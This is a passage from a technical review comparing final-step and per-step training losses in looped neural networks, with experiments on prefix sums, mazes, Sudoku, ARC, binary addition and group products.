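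Their method, Dense Intermediate Consistency for Endpoints (DICE), adds losses at every step and uses the same readout throughout. Sharing the readout forces every state to hold its provisional answer in the same format, so the network can in principle stop at any step and give an answer. If each step had its own readout, the early states could use formats that no other readout could decode, and steps beyond the training range would have no trained readout.

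Truong and colleagues tested DICE on three iterative architectures. It gave near-perfect extrapolation on prefix sums, raised the share of exactly solved mazes by 7.4 percentage points, and made inference 6.6 times faster by letting the network stop early. The speed-up is the least surprising result, since training early answers is the obvious way to make early stopping work. The maze result matters more for choosing a loss because it is a gain in accuracy.

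The prefix-sum result is weaker evidence against final-step losses. Bansal and colleagues' networks with recall, trained with a loss on step 30 alone, reached 96.2% on 512-bit strings and kept improving for more than 400 steps beyond the training range. A final-step loss therefore doesn't always produce a plan for a fixed number of steps. The objection applies much better to their networks without recall, which broke down in long runs.

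A separate comparison also favours grading every step. The puzzle solver in *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) calls a network repeatedly until it has solved a puzzle, and each call runs 16 steps. With a loss on all 16 steps, the solver failed on 9 of 12,288 test puzzles, all because it ran out of time. With a loss on only the last step, it failed on 34 and gave wrong answers to 16 of those. The per-step version also needed fewer calls per puzzle, 3.9 compared with 6.2. The two versions differed only in the loss, so the improvement comes from the loss. However, the gain in accuracy is small, and the comparison measures performance on a fixed test set, not extrapolation.

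### Earlier per-step losses on the same tasks

Bansal and colleagues did not set out to compare final-step and per-step losses, but their prefix-sum experiments contain such a comparison. As with other forms of randomised depth, progressive training is on average a weighted per-step loss with repeated-answer targets. The chance that its random exit falls on step t is

p(t) = (1/m)·[1/m + 1/(m−1) + … + 1/(m−t+1)]

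The weight on each step rises from about 0.1% at step 1 to 13% at step 30, so late steps get most of it. The prefix-sum experiments used α = 1, which leaves out the separate full-length run.

The researchers also tried setting n to 0 every time. The exit is then equally likely to be any of the 30 steps, and gradients flow through the whole run. On average, this is an ordinary per-step loss with equal weights. A third version, suggested by a reviewer, used a per-step loss with weights that increased over the run. In the table, these weights are assumed to rise linearly.

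| Loss, all with recall | Weight on steps 1–10 | Steps 11–20 | Steps 21–30 | 512-bit strings solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final step only | 0% | 0% | 100% | 96.2% ± 3.7 |
| Progressive training | 7% | 24% | 69% | 97.1% ± 1.9 |
| Random exit, n always 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 90.3% ± 6.0 |
| Increasing weights | 12% | 33% | 55% | 72.5% ± 8.9 |

The equal-weight version did slightly worse than the final-step loss, but the ranges overlap, so there is no clear harm or benefit. Weights that increased over the steps did clearly worse. On mazes, a network trained with them solved 93.8% at 33×33 and none at 59×59, although its training accuracy was above 99%. This resembles Chen's reachability experiment, where accuracy with per-step losses stayed high a little beyond the training range but not far beyond it. Bansal and colleagues describe these runs as preliminary, and more tuning might have improved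 them.

They conclude from the second and third rows that drawing n at random helps. That may be right, but changing n altered two things at once. It shortened the path of the gradients, and it moved weight from early exits to late ones. Either could account for the seven-point difference. (In *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, truncating the gradients by itself didn't help on simulated state machines.)

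These results are hard to reconcile with the success of DICE. The shared readout can't explain the difference, because Bansal and colleagues also used one readout for all steps. The architectures or the weight given to each step might explain it. A direct test would be to train the same architecture separately with each of DICE, progressive training and a final-step loss, then compare the results on 512-bit strings.

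### Why early grading did more harm on reachability

Even with the equal-weight loss, prefix-sum networks could solve strings 16 times as long as those in training. In Chen's experiment, much less grading of early steps was enough to reduce accuracy to chance on 10-hop paths, which are only twice as long as the longest training path. Three differences between the tasks might explain the different results.

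A network can fill in the answers to prefix sums and mazes gradually. With five layers per step, it can compute the first 10 bits of a 32-bit answer after step 1 and another 5 with each further step, until it can compute the whole string at step 6. If all 30 steps have equal weight, only about 6% of the loss falls on bits that the network can't yet compute.

Dead-end filling also makes steady progress, because every cell it blocks stays correctly labelled as off the path. The answer to a reachability query can't be partly correct in this way, because it is a single yes or no.

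But the amount of premature grading can't be the whole explanation. With α = 0.1, only about 3% of the loss in Chen's experiment fell on answers that the network couldn't yet work out, a smaller share than in the equal-weight prefix-sum experiment. Whether a premature answer can be guessed probably matters more. If a network is missing even one random bit of a prefix sum, the answer is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the other bits are, so no clue can reduce the loss below what the network gets by giving each a probability of one half. On reachability, the network can reduce the loss by using the number of edges at a node as a clue.

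Guessing can't explain why increasing weights did so badly on prefix sums. A loss on every step may reward speed, since every bit the network gets right sooner lowers the total, and the fastest methods for 32 bits may not work for 512. But progressive training also rewards speed, and it doubled the network's speed without reducing the length of problem it could solve, so this explanation needs more evidence.

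The weight on early steps could also matter. Progressive training puts only about 1% of its weight on steps 1 to 4 with α = 1, and about 0.01% with the α = 0.01 that worked best on mazes. The smallest amount Chen tried put 6% there. In their survey of looped transformers, Le and colleagues similarly conclude that intermediate losses can improve both early and final answers, but that too much emphasis on early ones may involve a trade-off. Yet the random-exit loss put 13% of its weight on steps 1 to 4 and still solved 90% of the 512-bit strings. So weight on early steps seems to be most harmful when the data contain cues that let the network guess. Training Chen's network with α = 0.01 would show whether a small enough weight is harmless even with such data.

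The third difference is recall. Chen's block gets the graph's edges at every step through the attention mask, but it gets the original node vectors only at the start. The lack of recall can't explain the harm by itself, because the final-step networks also lacked it and could solve 10-hop paths. But it could make early guessing more damaging, because a network that stores a guess in its hidden state might overwrite something it needs later and be unable to recover it. Adding recall to Chen's network and repeating the run with α = 0.1 would test this.

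The step embeddings in Chen's network might matter too, since Bansal and colleagues designed their training to stop networks from learning behaviour tied to particular steps. Removing the embeddings would make it harder for Chen's network to guess at step 1 and switch to following edges later, so it might either stop guessing or follow edges less reliably.

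## Sudoku and ARC puzzles: grading repeated attempts against the same solution

In 2025, two small iterative networks solved Sudokus that the large language models of the time could not. Both use a form of per-step loss called deep supervision, which gives the network up to 16 attempts at a puzzle and grades each one against the full solution. Networks trained on only 1,000 Sudokus seem to need it, although no experiment has separated the effect of the grading from that of the extra computation that comes with it. Critics argue that deep supervision makes networks guess. One of the two networks behaves as if it were guessing, but there is little evidence that the loss is the cause. The best-known result in favour of grading only the last step came from a network trained on about 3,800 times as many distinct puzzles.

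### How deep supervision works

Researchers at Sapient, a company in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) in June 2025. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, simplified it into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). Both group their steps into segments. The network updates its hidden state several times within a segment, gives a complete answer at the end, and starts the next segment from the state it has reached:

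```
for each puzzle x with solution y:
    state = starting state
    repeat up to 16 times:
        run one segment, updating state from state and x
        answer = readout(state)
        loss = cross-entropy(answer, y)
        backpropagate through the last steps of this segment
        update the weights
        treat state as a constant from here on
        stop if the network predicts that answer is correct
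```

HRM has 27 million parameters and splits its hidden state into two parts, each updated by its own four-layer network. A segment updates the first part four times and the second part twice, and gradients flow only through the last update of each. TRM uses a single two-layer network to update both parts of its state. One part holds the current answer and the other holds the working. On Sudoku, TRM repeats a cycle of six updates to the working and one to the answer. A segment is three cycles, or 21 updates, and gradients flow through all of the last cycle. Sixteen segments take 336 updates.

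Within a segment, this is a final-step loss. Over the whole puzzle it is a per-step loss with repeated-answer targets, and *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) writes it as a plain sum of the segment losses. The main difference from an ordinary per-step loss is that gradients don't cross from one segment to the next. Let s(1) be the state after the first segment, ℓ(2) the loss after the second and θ the weights. The full gradient of ℓ(2) has two terms:

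dℓ(2)/dθ = [∂ℓ(2)/∂θ with s(1) held fixed] + ∂ℓ(2)/∂s(1) · ds(1)/dθ

The second term measures how the first segment could have left the second segment a better starting point. An ordinary per-step loss with gradients through all steps includes this term, but deep supervision drops it. The first segment therefore learns only to improve its own answer, even if a messier state would have been more useful later. Dropping the term limits the memory needed for training to that of one segment, however many segments the network runs.

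The weights also change after every segment, so a puzzle's later attempts start from states that slightly older weights produced. Progressive training, used on prefix sums and mazes, also starts from states that the network reached without gradients, but it grades the output at one randomly chosen step instead of grading every attempt.

Stopping early makes first attempts a larger share of the graded answers. HRM and TRM learn to predict whether their current answer is right, and training moves on to a new puzzle when they predict that it is. On Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard puzzles, HRM averaged fewer than two segments per puzzle during training, so first attempts made up more than half of the graded answers. In testing, both networks run all 16 segments.

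### How much of the performance depends on it?

The most cited evidence comes from ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, published in August 2025. In each ARC-AGI puzzle, the solver sees two or three pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. HRM's developers had reported a score of 41% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI's first version, and ARC Prize measured 32% on hidden tasks.

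ARC Prize then varied the maximum number of segments in training. Raising the maximum from one to two added 13 percentage points on the public tasks, and raising it from one to eight doubled the score. The two-part design that gives HRM its name mattered much less, since an ordinary transformer of the same size, trained the same way, came within about 5 points of HRM's score.

Most of the benefit came from using several segments in training rather than in testing. ARC Prize tested a network with just one segment after it had been trained with up to 16, and it scored more than 15 points higher than a network trained with one. Since the network made only one attempt in this test, training on later attempts must have improved the first one.

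These experiments don't isolate the effect of the loss, because each extra segment adds computation, another graded answer and another weight update for the same puzzle, and ARC Prize changed all three together. Running a network for 16 segments but training it on only the last answer would show how much grading the earlier answers contributes.

ARC is also a poor test of whether a network has learned an algorithm. HRM receives each new grid with a code identifying the task, but without the task's example pairs, so it has to learn during training which rule goes with each code. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that TRM solved nothing when given a blank or random code. Voting over 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle added 10.75 points to TRM's score. These scores measure how well a network learns particular rules from a few examples, not how well it extrapolates to larger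 problems.

Sudoku-Extreme is closer to the other tasks in this field, because all the puzzles follow the same rules. It has 1,000 training puzzles, each with 1,000 shuffled copies, and about 423,000 test puzzles. An answer counts only if the whole grid is right. HRM scores 55.0% and TRM 87.4%. The many TRM variants that Jolicoeur-Martineau tested all used deep supervision, so the table shows how much accuracy can vary when loss placement stays the same.

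| Version of TRM, all graded after every segment | Sudoku-Extreme |
|---|---|
| Standard | 87.4% |
| No averaging of the weights over training | 79.9% |
| Two cycles of three steps per segment, instead of three cycles of seven | 73.7% |
| One-part hidden state | 71.9% |
| Gradients through only the last two steps of a segment | 56.5% |

Shortening the gradient path lowered TRM's score by about 31 points, almost to HRM's score. So a large part of TRM's advantage comes from how far gradients reach within a segment. Grading more attempts at the same puzzle doesn't always help. Generalisation dropped substantially when Jolicoeur-Martineau removed early stopping, probably because the network spent too long on each puzzle and saw fewer of them. But on ARC, ARC Prize found that early stopping made only a few points' difference.

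Mohamud and Ravanelli (2026) tried removing deep supervision in *Random Recursive Models*. Their network picks a layer at random from a small pool at each step. With two layers and deep supervision over 32 segments, it scored 87.2% on Sudoku-Extreme, about the same as TRM. Without deep supervision, it memorised the training puzzles and generalised poorly. The paper gives no accuracy for that version, so the size of the effect is unknown.

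The same kind of network did well without deep supervision on Maze-Hard, where the task is to find the shortest path through a 30×30 maze. Mohamud and Ravanelli ran it for 16 steps, graded only the last answer and sent gradients through every step. It solved 82.9% of the test mazes, and 87.1% when they ran it for 24 steps. TRM's published score is 85.3%, which Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, later raised to 94.5% by correcting the solutions given for rotated and reflected training mazes. That correction might have helped the random-layer network too. Even with only 1,000 training mazes, a final-step loss can work without deep supervision.

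Deep supervision does not always prevent memorisation. Glass and colleagues built a variant of TRM with a single hidden state, in which some entries change quickly and others slowly, and only the slow ones determine the answer. It scored 91.2% on Sudoku-Extreme. When they made every entry change at full speed and kept deep supervision, the network solved 99.3% of the training puzzles but only 55.0% of the test puzzles. Even their standard TRM's test accuracy fell from a peak of 88.3% to 77.3% by the end of training, while its training accuracy kept rising.

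### What looks like guessing in HRM

A network graded on its first attempt at a very hard puzzle might learn to guess, as Chen's networks did on graph reachability. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) studied how HRM solves Sudoku-Extreme puzzles and concluded that it guesses.

They first gave HRM very easy puzzles, made by blanking out one row or a single cell of a completed grid. HRM stayed on the correct solution for only about 75% of them. Sometimes it filled the blanks correctly in the first few segments and then changed its answer. In rarer cases, it never solved a puzzle with only one missing digit. On the hard test puzzles, however, it kept the correct answer once it had found it.

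This fits the definition of a shortcut, because the network does well on puzzles like those in training but fails on puzzles that any correct method would solve easily. Ren and Liu attribute the failure to the combination of uniformly hard training puzzles and gradients that stay within a segment. The network is trained to solve an extremely hard puzzle within a single segment, and it gets little practice at finishing a nearly solved one.

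They fixed the problem by adding an easier copy of each training puzzle, with some of the blanks filled in. HRM then solved the easy puzzles and kept the solutions, and its accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose from 55.0% to 59.9%. The loss function was the same as before, so deep supervision doesn't cause this failure by itself.

Ren and Liu also tracked the loss on individual hard puzzles from segment to segment. It usually drops quickly to a fairly low value, stays there for many segments, and then either falls to zero almost at once or never reaches it. The average loss over the test set falls smoothly because different puzzles reach the sudden drop at different times.

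During the long plateau, the hidden state often stays near a false fixed point, one whose answer is wrong. Ren and Liu mapped one puzzle in detail and found a false fixed point and a correct one. When they started HRM closer to the correct one, it solved the puzzle in one or two segments, but when they started it closer to the false one, it stayed there for many segments or permanently.

Ren and Liu measured how wrong an answer was by counting conflicts, meaning surplus digits in every row, column and box. A row with three 7s, for example, adds 2 to the count. The answer at the false fixed point had fewer conflicts than its neighbours. Moving from there towards the correct state slightly increased the number of conflicts before reducing it to zero. A procedure that accepted only immediate improvements would get stuck at such a point, though Ren and Liu caution that HRM may not be minimising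 conflicts at all.

If HRM gets stuck because of where it starts, giving it several different starts should help. Swapping digits throughout a Sudoku, such as every 3 with every 8, gives an equivalent puzzle that is a new input for HRM. Running HRM on nine relabelled copies of each puzzle and taking a majority vote over its answers raised accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%. Voting among ten saved versions of the network from the same training run gave 64.2%. Combining both kinds of voting with the easier training puzzles gave 96.9%.

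TRM also benefits from repeated attempts. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026) adds random noise to the hidden state in many parallel runs and picks the answer that the network rates most likely to be correct. With 100 runs per puzzle, Mohamud and Ravanelli raised TRM's accuracy on 1,000 test puzzles from 87.2% to 98.4%. So for most of the puzzles that TRM normally fails, it can reach the solution from a different hidden state.

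This differs from the guessing in Chen's experiment, because statistical clues about single cells can't solve a hard Sudoku. A network with an independent 90% chance of getting each of 55 blanks right would complete the grid about 0.3% of the time. HRM solves more than half of the test puzzles, so it must take account of how the cells constrain one another. Its behaviour looks more like a search that tries a plausible grid, gets stuck and sometimes escapes. People often need trial and error to solve very hard Sudokus too, so a sudden solution after a long plateau isn't in itself a sign of a shortcut.

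Deep supervision could still make false fixed points more common. Training computes the loss cell by cell, so an early segment can reduce it by putting a likely digit in each blank, even if some digits conflict. Gradients stop at the end of each segment, so training doesn't penalize a segment for leaving a state that later segments can't escape. However, Ren and Liu didn't train HRM with another loss, and a network graded only on its last answer might get stuck just as often.

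### The Recursive Stem Model: grading only the last answer

Hakimi (2026) argues in *Form Follows Function* that deep supervision makes a network greedy. On this account, grading every answer favours states that resemble a solution early, even when the network would do better to explore inconsistent states first. Grading only the last answer leaves the network free to explore them.

Hakimi's Recursive Stem Model keeps TRM's two-part state and shared block but trains them differently:

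1. Run H cycles, each with L updates to the working and one to the answer, and grade only the answer after the last cycle.
2. Normally send gradients through the last cycle alone. On Sudoku, a random 1% of training passes extend them to the one before it.
3. Increase H and L in stages as training proceeds, with H reaching about 20.

In testing, the network can run for thousands of cycles. Hakimi reports 97.5% accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme after about an hour of training on one GPU, compared with about 87% for TRM. This accuracy didn't fall as the number of cycles grew. On Maze-Hard, the network reached about 80%, below TRM's published score.

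The Sudoku comparison is unequal because, according to Glass and colleagues, Hakimi trained the Recursive Stem Model on all 3.8 million distinct puzzles in the full training set, while TRM was trained on 1,000 puzzles and their shuffled copies. When Glass and colleagues retrained the Recursive Stem Model on the smaller set with Hakimi's code and settings, it solved nearly every training puzzle but at best 20.5% of the test puzzles, compared with 88.3% for TRM. Hakimi's result shows that a network can learn Sudoku very well from a final-step loss when it has millions of examples, but it gives no reason to think that TRM would improve without deep supervision.

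The retest doesn't show that the final-step loss caused the poor generalisation, either. Hakimi chose the settings for a much larger training set. The two networks also differ in gradient path, depth schedule and number of training steps, and Hakimi, who spent about $50 on all the experiments, didn't test these differences separately. But Mohamud and Ravanelli saw the same pattern when they removed deep supervision from a different network, which makes it more likely that grading repeated attempts helps when Sudoku puzzles are scarce.

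There is also a problem with the argument about greed. Let c(j) be the state after j segments of TRM or j cycles of the Recursive Stem Model, treated as a constant, and let G be one more segment or cycle. If TRM runs all 16 segments, its training loss on a puzzle is

ℓ(R(G(c(0), x)), y) + ℓ(R(G(c(1), x)), y) + … + ℓ(R(G(c(15), x)), y)

while the Recursive Stem Model nearly always uses

ℓ(R(G(c(H−1), x)), y)

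Hakimi's loss is a single term of the same form as TRM's. Both train the block to go from its current state to the full solution in one more application of G. Neither trains a cycle to leave a state that will be useful several cycles later, because gradients don't cross between cycles. The Recursive Stem Model's early answers are ungraded, but almost nothing in its training directly teaches it to use early cycles to prepare for later ones. If short-sighted training makes TRM greedy, most of that short-sightedness remains in Hakimi's design.

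The schedule narrows the difference further because increasing the depth during training spreads the loss over several exits, as randomised depth does. Training starts with two cycles or a few more and uses the maximum only for about the last 5% of updates. This teaches the block to produce full solutions at many depths, including shallow ones.

Hakimi's behavioural evidence for greed comes from mazes. The network seemed to find some path first and then improve it. Hakimi suggests that a network trained with deep supervision would probably have used a different strategy, but the comparison didn't include one. Deep supervision doesn't stop a network from correcting early mistakes when it runs for longer. The single-state variant from Glass and colleagues was graded after every segment, for up to 16 segments. Its accuracy rose from 85.1% after 8 segments to 91.2% after 16 and 96.7% after 64.

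A fair test of Hakimi's claim would keep TRM's data, segments, gradient path and number of weight updates, and change only which segments' answers the loss grades. If grading only the last segment reduced the number of false fixed points, that would support the claim. Another version that let gradients cross between segments would show whether the short-sightedness comes from the loss or from stopping the gradients.

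### Targets that improve from segment to segment

In *Latent Reasoning in TRMs is Secretly a Policy Improvement Operator*, Asadulaev, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) still grade the answer after every segment, but against a different target each time. Their method, Deep Improvement Supervision, uses partly corrupted copies of the solution as targets for the early segments. With six segments, the first target might hide five sixths of the cells, the second four sixths, and the last none. The method picks the hidden cells at random, so it needs no knowledge of how to solve the puzzle.

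On the first version of ARC-AGI, where a solver gets two attempts at each answer, the smaller networks improved greatly:

| Network | TRM | Deep Improvement Supervision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 million parameters | 12.0% | 24.0% |
| 7 million parameters, three steps per segment | 27.1% | 40.0% |
| 7 million parameters, TRM with its usual number of steps | 40.4% | 41.3% |

In the second row, the new method ran six segments and TRM up to 16, so the new method scored higher with less computation. Its advantage nearly disappeared against the full-sized TRM. On N-Queens, a puzzle about placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, both methods reached 69%, but the new method needed far fewer steps. On Sudoku, it only matched TRM's final accuracy with the same computing budget, and it learned more slowly.

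Besides changing the targets, Asadulaev and colleagues removed early stopping, gave the network the segment number as an input and, outside the Sudoku test, ran fewer segments. Any of these other changes could have contributed to the gains on ARC.

The random targets may also differ less from TRM's than they appear to. Suppose the target hides each cell with probability β, using a special "hidden" symbol. The network can't know which cells the method will hide, so the expected loss on a cell is

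β·(−log p(hidden)) + (1 − β)·(−log p(correct digit))

where p is the probability that the network gives to each symbol. The best it can do is to give "hidden" a probability of β and divide the rest among the digits according to how likely each one is. Learning β is easy and has nothing to do with the puzzle. What remains is the ordinary loss against the full solution, multiplied by 1 − β.

With randomly hidden cells, Deep Improvement Supervision is therefore, on average, a repeated-answer loss that gives early segments less weight. In the six-segment example, the weights are in the ratio 1:2:3:4:5:6, so the first three segments get 29% of the total, compared with 50% under equal weights. The gains on ARC may therefore come more from putting less weight on early answers, or from one of the other changes, than from having a distinct target for each segment.

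This would also help explain why the method did no better on Sudoku, where its targets contain no information about which cells the network could work out first. Asadulaev and colleagues suggest that Sudoku may need targets designed for the task, and mention puzzle solvers as one possible source. A solver could fill in the cells that follow directly from the given digits, then the cells that follow from those, and so on. Each segment's target would then show which deductions to make next, as the correct node does when a network follows links. The hardest puzzles would remain a problem because they require trying a digit and sometimes taking it back, and targets that only add correct digits don't show how to do that.

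## Binary addition and group products: how the number of training steps selects the algorithm

The Sudoku experiments were mostly about which answers to grade. Experiments on binary addition and on products in finite groups use one exit for each training example and vary how many steps the network runs before that exit. The number of steps largely determines how fast the network works through its input. Choosing this number at random makes separate training runs more alike and a network less sensitive to running for too long, but does less to extend the reach of the best runs.

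### Adding longer numbers than in training

In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026) trained networks to add two binary numbers, such as 1011 + 0110 = 10001. An answer counts as correct only if every digit is right and the network marks the end in the right place. The numbers had fewer than 20 digits in training and 20 to 60 in testing. The shared block has three transformer layers and receives the original problem at every step.

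For numbers with n digits, the loss is ℓ(a(K), y), and the schedules differ in how they set K:

- Fixed: K = 20.
- Matched: K = n.
- Window: K = n + Δ, where Δ is a random whole number from −5 to 5 (or −10 to 10), and K stays between 1 and 20.

Matched depth ties the number of steps to the length of the problem. A 12-digit sum always has its exit at step 12, so the network never has to produce the answer by step 11 or keep it until step 13. It could learn a computation that is right only when the step count equals the length, and its training loss would be the same as for a procedure that finishes and holds its answer. Kuo and colleagues call this link between step count and length a spurious correlation and blame it for the instability they found on longer numbers. It can't be the only cause, because runs on the fixed schedule, which gives every sum 20 steps whatever its length, were unstable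 too. Both schedules give each problem only one exit.

Kuo and colleagues measured this instability by training 32 networks per schedule, with different starting weights and data order. Among networks that did equally well on short numbers, some stayed accurate far beyond 20 digits, while others failed soon after 20. Averaged over the test lengths, the standard deviation of accuracy across runs was 0.087 with fixed depth and 0.122 with matched depth. For ordinary transformers with 3 and 60 layers, it was 0.009 and 0.005. This comparison makes the ordinary transformers look better than they were, because their accuracy dropped sharply past the training lengths, and networks that all fail can't differ by much.

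Holding either the starting weights or the data order constant did not remove the spread between runs. It stayed at about 0.09 with fixed depth and rose to about 0.16 with matched depth. As the fixed number of steps rose from 10 to 20, the average network could add longer numbers, but the runs also differed more.

### Grading a window of steps

Kuo and colleagues report two kinds of accuracy. Best-step accuracy counts a problem as solved if the answer is right after any step up to n + 2, so picking the step requires knowing the correct answer. Stopping accuracy counts only the answer at the step picked by a rule chosen in advance, which for both the matched and window schedules is to stop after n steps. The table gives best-step accuracy, then stopping accuracy, both averaged over lengths 20 to 60. The figure in brackets is the standard deviation across runs of average best-step accuracy,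 a slightly different measure of spread from the one above.

| Task | Matched | Window of ±5 | Learned stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 22.1%, 14.3% (9.9) | 30.9%, 29.6% (5.9) | 45.0%, 39.2% (2.7) |
| Dyck-1, a test of nested structure | 66.6%, 34.2% (33.3) | 88.2%, 85.4% (18.7) | 97.5%, 93.2% (3.6) |
| Listing the distinct symbols | 78.5%, 64.5% (17.5) | 73.2%, 68.8% (9.3) | 82.8%, 77.5% (3.3) |
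| Copying | 68.7%, 43.8% (13.2) | 55.9%, 54.4% (8.5) | 43.2%, 41.3% (2.7) |

The window reduced the spread and raised stopping accuracy on all four tasks. Best-step accuracy rose on two tasks and fell on two. Stopping accuracy is the better guide to practical use. Best-step accuracy may favour unstable networks, since a network whose answer keeps changing gets more chances to be right. On addition, the window made answers change less between steps, and accuracy stayed high over a wider range of step counts.

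A window of ±10 also kept the spread low on addition, but typical accuracy was lower than at ±5. The wider window sometimes stops a 12-digit sum after two steps, which may be too early to finish it. Stopping too early probably does less harm here than on graph reachability, because most of a sum's digits can be computed early. If the digits are random, the two numbers have the same digit at half the positions, where the outgoing carry doesn't depend on the incoming one, so only about 3% of the answer's digits depend on anything more than five places back.

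Randomised depth is on average a per-step loss, so grading every step in the window at every update should also make the runs more consistent. When Kuo and colleagues tested this on addition, the spread fell further, to 3.9 points. The benefit therefore comes from grading several nearby steps and doesn't require randomness. However, random draws gave higher stopping accuracy, 29.6% compared with 26.2%.

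Their explanation is that the gradient from an exit at step k has a part common to nearby exits and a part specific to k:

G(k) = G(shared) + ξ(k)

Averaging over m exits keeps the part they share and cancels much of what is specific to each exit, unless the specific parts are strongly correlated. If those parts are equally large and unrelated, averaging 11 of them leaves a remainder about 30% as large as each one. This explains why runs might become more alike, but the shared direction may not lead to a procedure that works on longer numbers.

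### Learning when to stop

The learned schedule in the table, RL-Halting, replaces the window with a distribution that the network learns during training. After each step, a small layer takes the average hidden state and outputs a probability of stopping. These probabilities define the same kind of distribution as in PonderNet. Training samples one stopping step, computes the loss on the answer at that step, and uses the negative loss as a reward for the stopping layer. An extra term encourages the distribution to stay spread out. The stopping layer's error signal doesn't reach the shared block, so the block learns only from the loss on the answer.

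On addition, the distribution moved towards later steps as the numbers got longer. RL-Halting had the highest accuracy and the smallest spread on three of the four tasks, but it needed tuning. Without the term that keeps the distribution spread out, it settled on one early step and best-step accuracy on addition fell to 12.5%. With that term 100 times stronger than usual, accuracy was 31.4%. A version that weighted the loss at every step by its stopping probability, as PonderNet does, scored 29.4% with a spread of 15.1 points. Kuo and colleagues suggest that the cause is a feedback loop in which a step that gets slightly more probability gets more training, which raises its probability further.

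On copying, the runs with learned stopping consistently learned a poor computation. The spread was only 2.7 points, but stopping accuracy was 41.3%, compared with 54.4% for the window. The reward may explain this, because it depends only on the loss at training lengths. A stopping step that makes short lists easy gets a high reward even if the method learned at that step fails on long lists.

### Products in a group, and ways to avoid computing them in order

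The addition experiments show that the schedule affects what a network learns, but they don't show which procedure it learns. Zhang and colleagues chose a task whose partial results make the procedure easier to see. The network reads a list of shuffles and must give the effect of the first shuffle, then of the first two combined, and so on to the end.

Four cards in the order ABCD can be shuffled three times by swapping the first two cards, moving the last card to the front, and swapping the first two again. The cards become BACD, then DBAC, then BDAC. The targets are the combined shuffles that produce these three arrangements. Order matters, because doing the second shuffle before the first would give ADBC instead of DBAC. The 24 possible shuffles of four cards form a group called S4. Prefix sums are the same task with a group of two elements, "flip" and "don't flip".

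The obvious method applies one shuffle at a time, but much shallower methods exist. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies them for finite automata, which have a finite number of states and update their state as they read each input. For any finite automaton, a transformer can combine neighbouring inputs in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which takes about six rounds for 64 shuffles.

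A transformer can simulate some automata with a depth that doesn't grow with the length of the list. For example, one attention layer can count all the 1s in a string at once and then check whether the count is odd. Liu and colleagues proved that such constant-depth solutions exist for any automaton that breaks down into simple counters and memory cells. These include S4, which breaks down into counters modulo 2 and 3, and Z60, which is addition modulo 60. The groups A5 (the 60 even shuffles of five cards) and S5 (all 120 shuffles) don't break down this way. No constant-depth transformer of reasonable size can simulate them unless two classes of circuits, TC⁰ and NC¹, are equal, which theorists don't expect.

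Liu and colleagues call these methods shortcuts because they use far fewer layers than the list has items. A fully learned shortcut is a valid algorithm and need not fail outside the training distribution, but the shortcuts that networks learn in practice often do. Ordinary transformers with up to 16 layers reached more than 99% accuracy on lists of 100 items for all 19 automata tested, taking the best of 20 runs. But on the odd-or-even task, they failed on longer strings and on strings with unusual numbers of 1s. They had probably learned to count the 1s, but to classify the count as odd or even only for counts that were common in training.

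### Networks work as slowly as the deadline allows

Zhang and colleagues applied the final readout after every step and measured how much of the list was correct from the start. In every network that learned S4 or A5, the correct part grew by a nearly constant number of shuffles per step. None of the S4 networks used the available constant-depth method. The speed v of this frontier matched the pace needed to finish on time:

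v ≈ (training length) / (training steps)

| Training steps for n shuffles of S4 | Speed needed | Median measured speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2n | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| n | 1 | 1.00 |
| n/2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| n/4 | 4 | 4.00 |

Each row covers two to four networks. In a fit to 23 networks, speed grew nearly in proportion to the pace needed (as its 0.98 power). The first row is the most surprising because its networks took two steps per shuffle, even though one step per shuffle would have let them finish in half the available steps.

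Bansal and colleagues trained prefix-sum networks with a final-step loss, and these networks also kept close to the pace their training required. Networks that followed links adjusted their pace less evenly.

The rule has limits. On A5, the measured speeds were 0.48, 1.00 and 1.90 for the three slower schedules, but only about 2.5 when the deadline required 4. On the odd-or-even task, networks never went slower than 1 to 1.5 bits per step, probably because combining two bits is so easy that slowing down has no benefit. Some S4 networks had about log₂ n + 3 steps, so they needed a speed of 4 for 32 shuffles and less for shorter lists. They settled at about 2 and didn't finish the longest lists in time.

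Such networks can finish the list if they run for extra steps at test time. The network trained on this logarithmic schedule got 69% of a 32-shuffle list correct after 8 steps and 97% after 16, but only 78% after 48. An S5 network trained with n steps got 13%, 26%, 51% and 99% correct after 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps, almost exactly one shuffle per step. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest stopping after n/v steps, where v is the number of shuffles processed per step, measured on short lists. In *Rotate the Loop* (2026), networks trained on group products with a random number of steps also improved when run for longer.

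The speed rule suggests another reason why a random window helped on addition. With matched depth, a network that handles one digit per step finishes on the last step, so it runs out of steps if it slows down on longer numbers. A window of ±5 sometimes requires a 12-digit answer by step 7, which encourages a faster pace. RL-Halting also did slightly better with at most 10 training steps than with 20. This explanation is a conjecture, since nobody has measured the speed of the addition networks.

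### Why the deadline sets a minimum speed

Zhang and colleagues apply the loss only at the last step, but they apply it to every position in the list. The network therefore receives targets for intermediate values, such as the combined effect of the first three shuffles, but training never specifies the step at which each value should appear.

Combined with matched depth, this comes close to a per-step loss. The networks had no position labels, so they almost certainly relied on causal attention, in which each position reads only itself and earlier positions. The first eight shuffles then go through the same computation whether the list has 8 items or 32. An 8-item list grades the first 8 products at step 8, a 9-item list grades the first 9 at step 9, and so on. With lengths spread evenly from 1 to N, the average loss is

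L = (1/N)·[ ℓ(product 1 after step 1) + ℓ(products 1–2 after step 2) + … + ℓ(products 1–N after step N) ]

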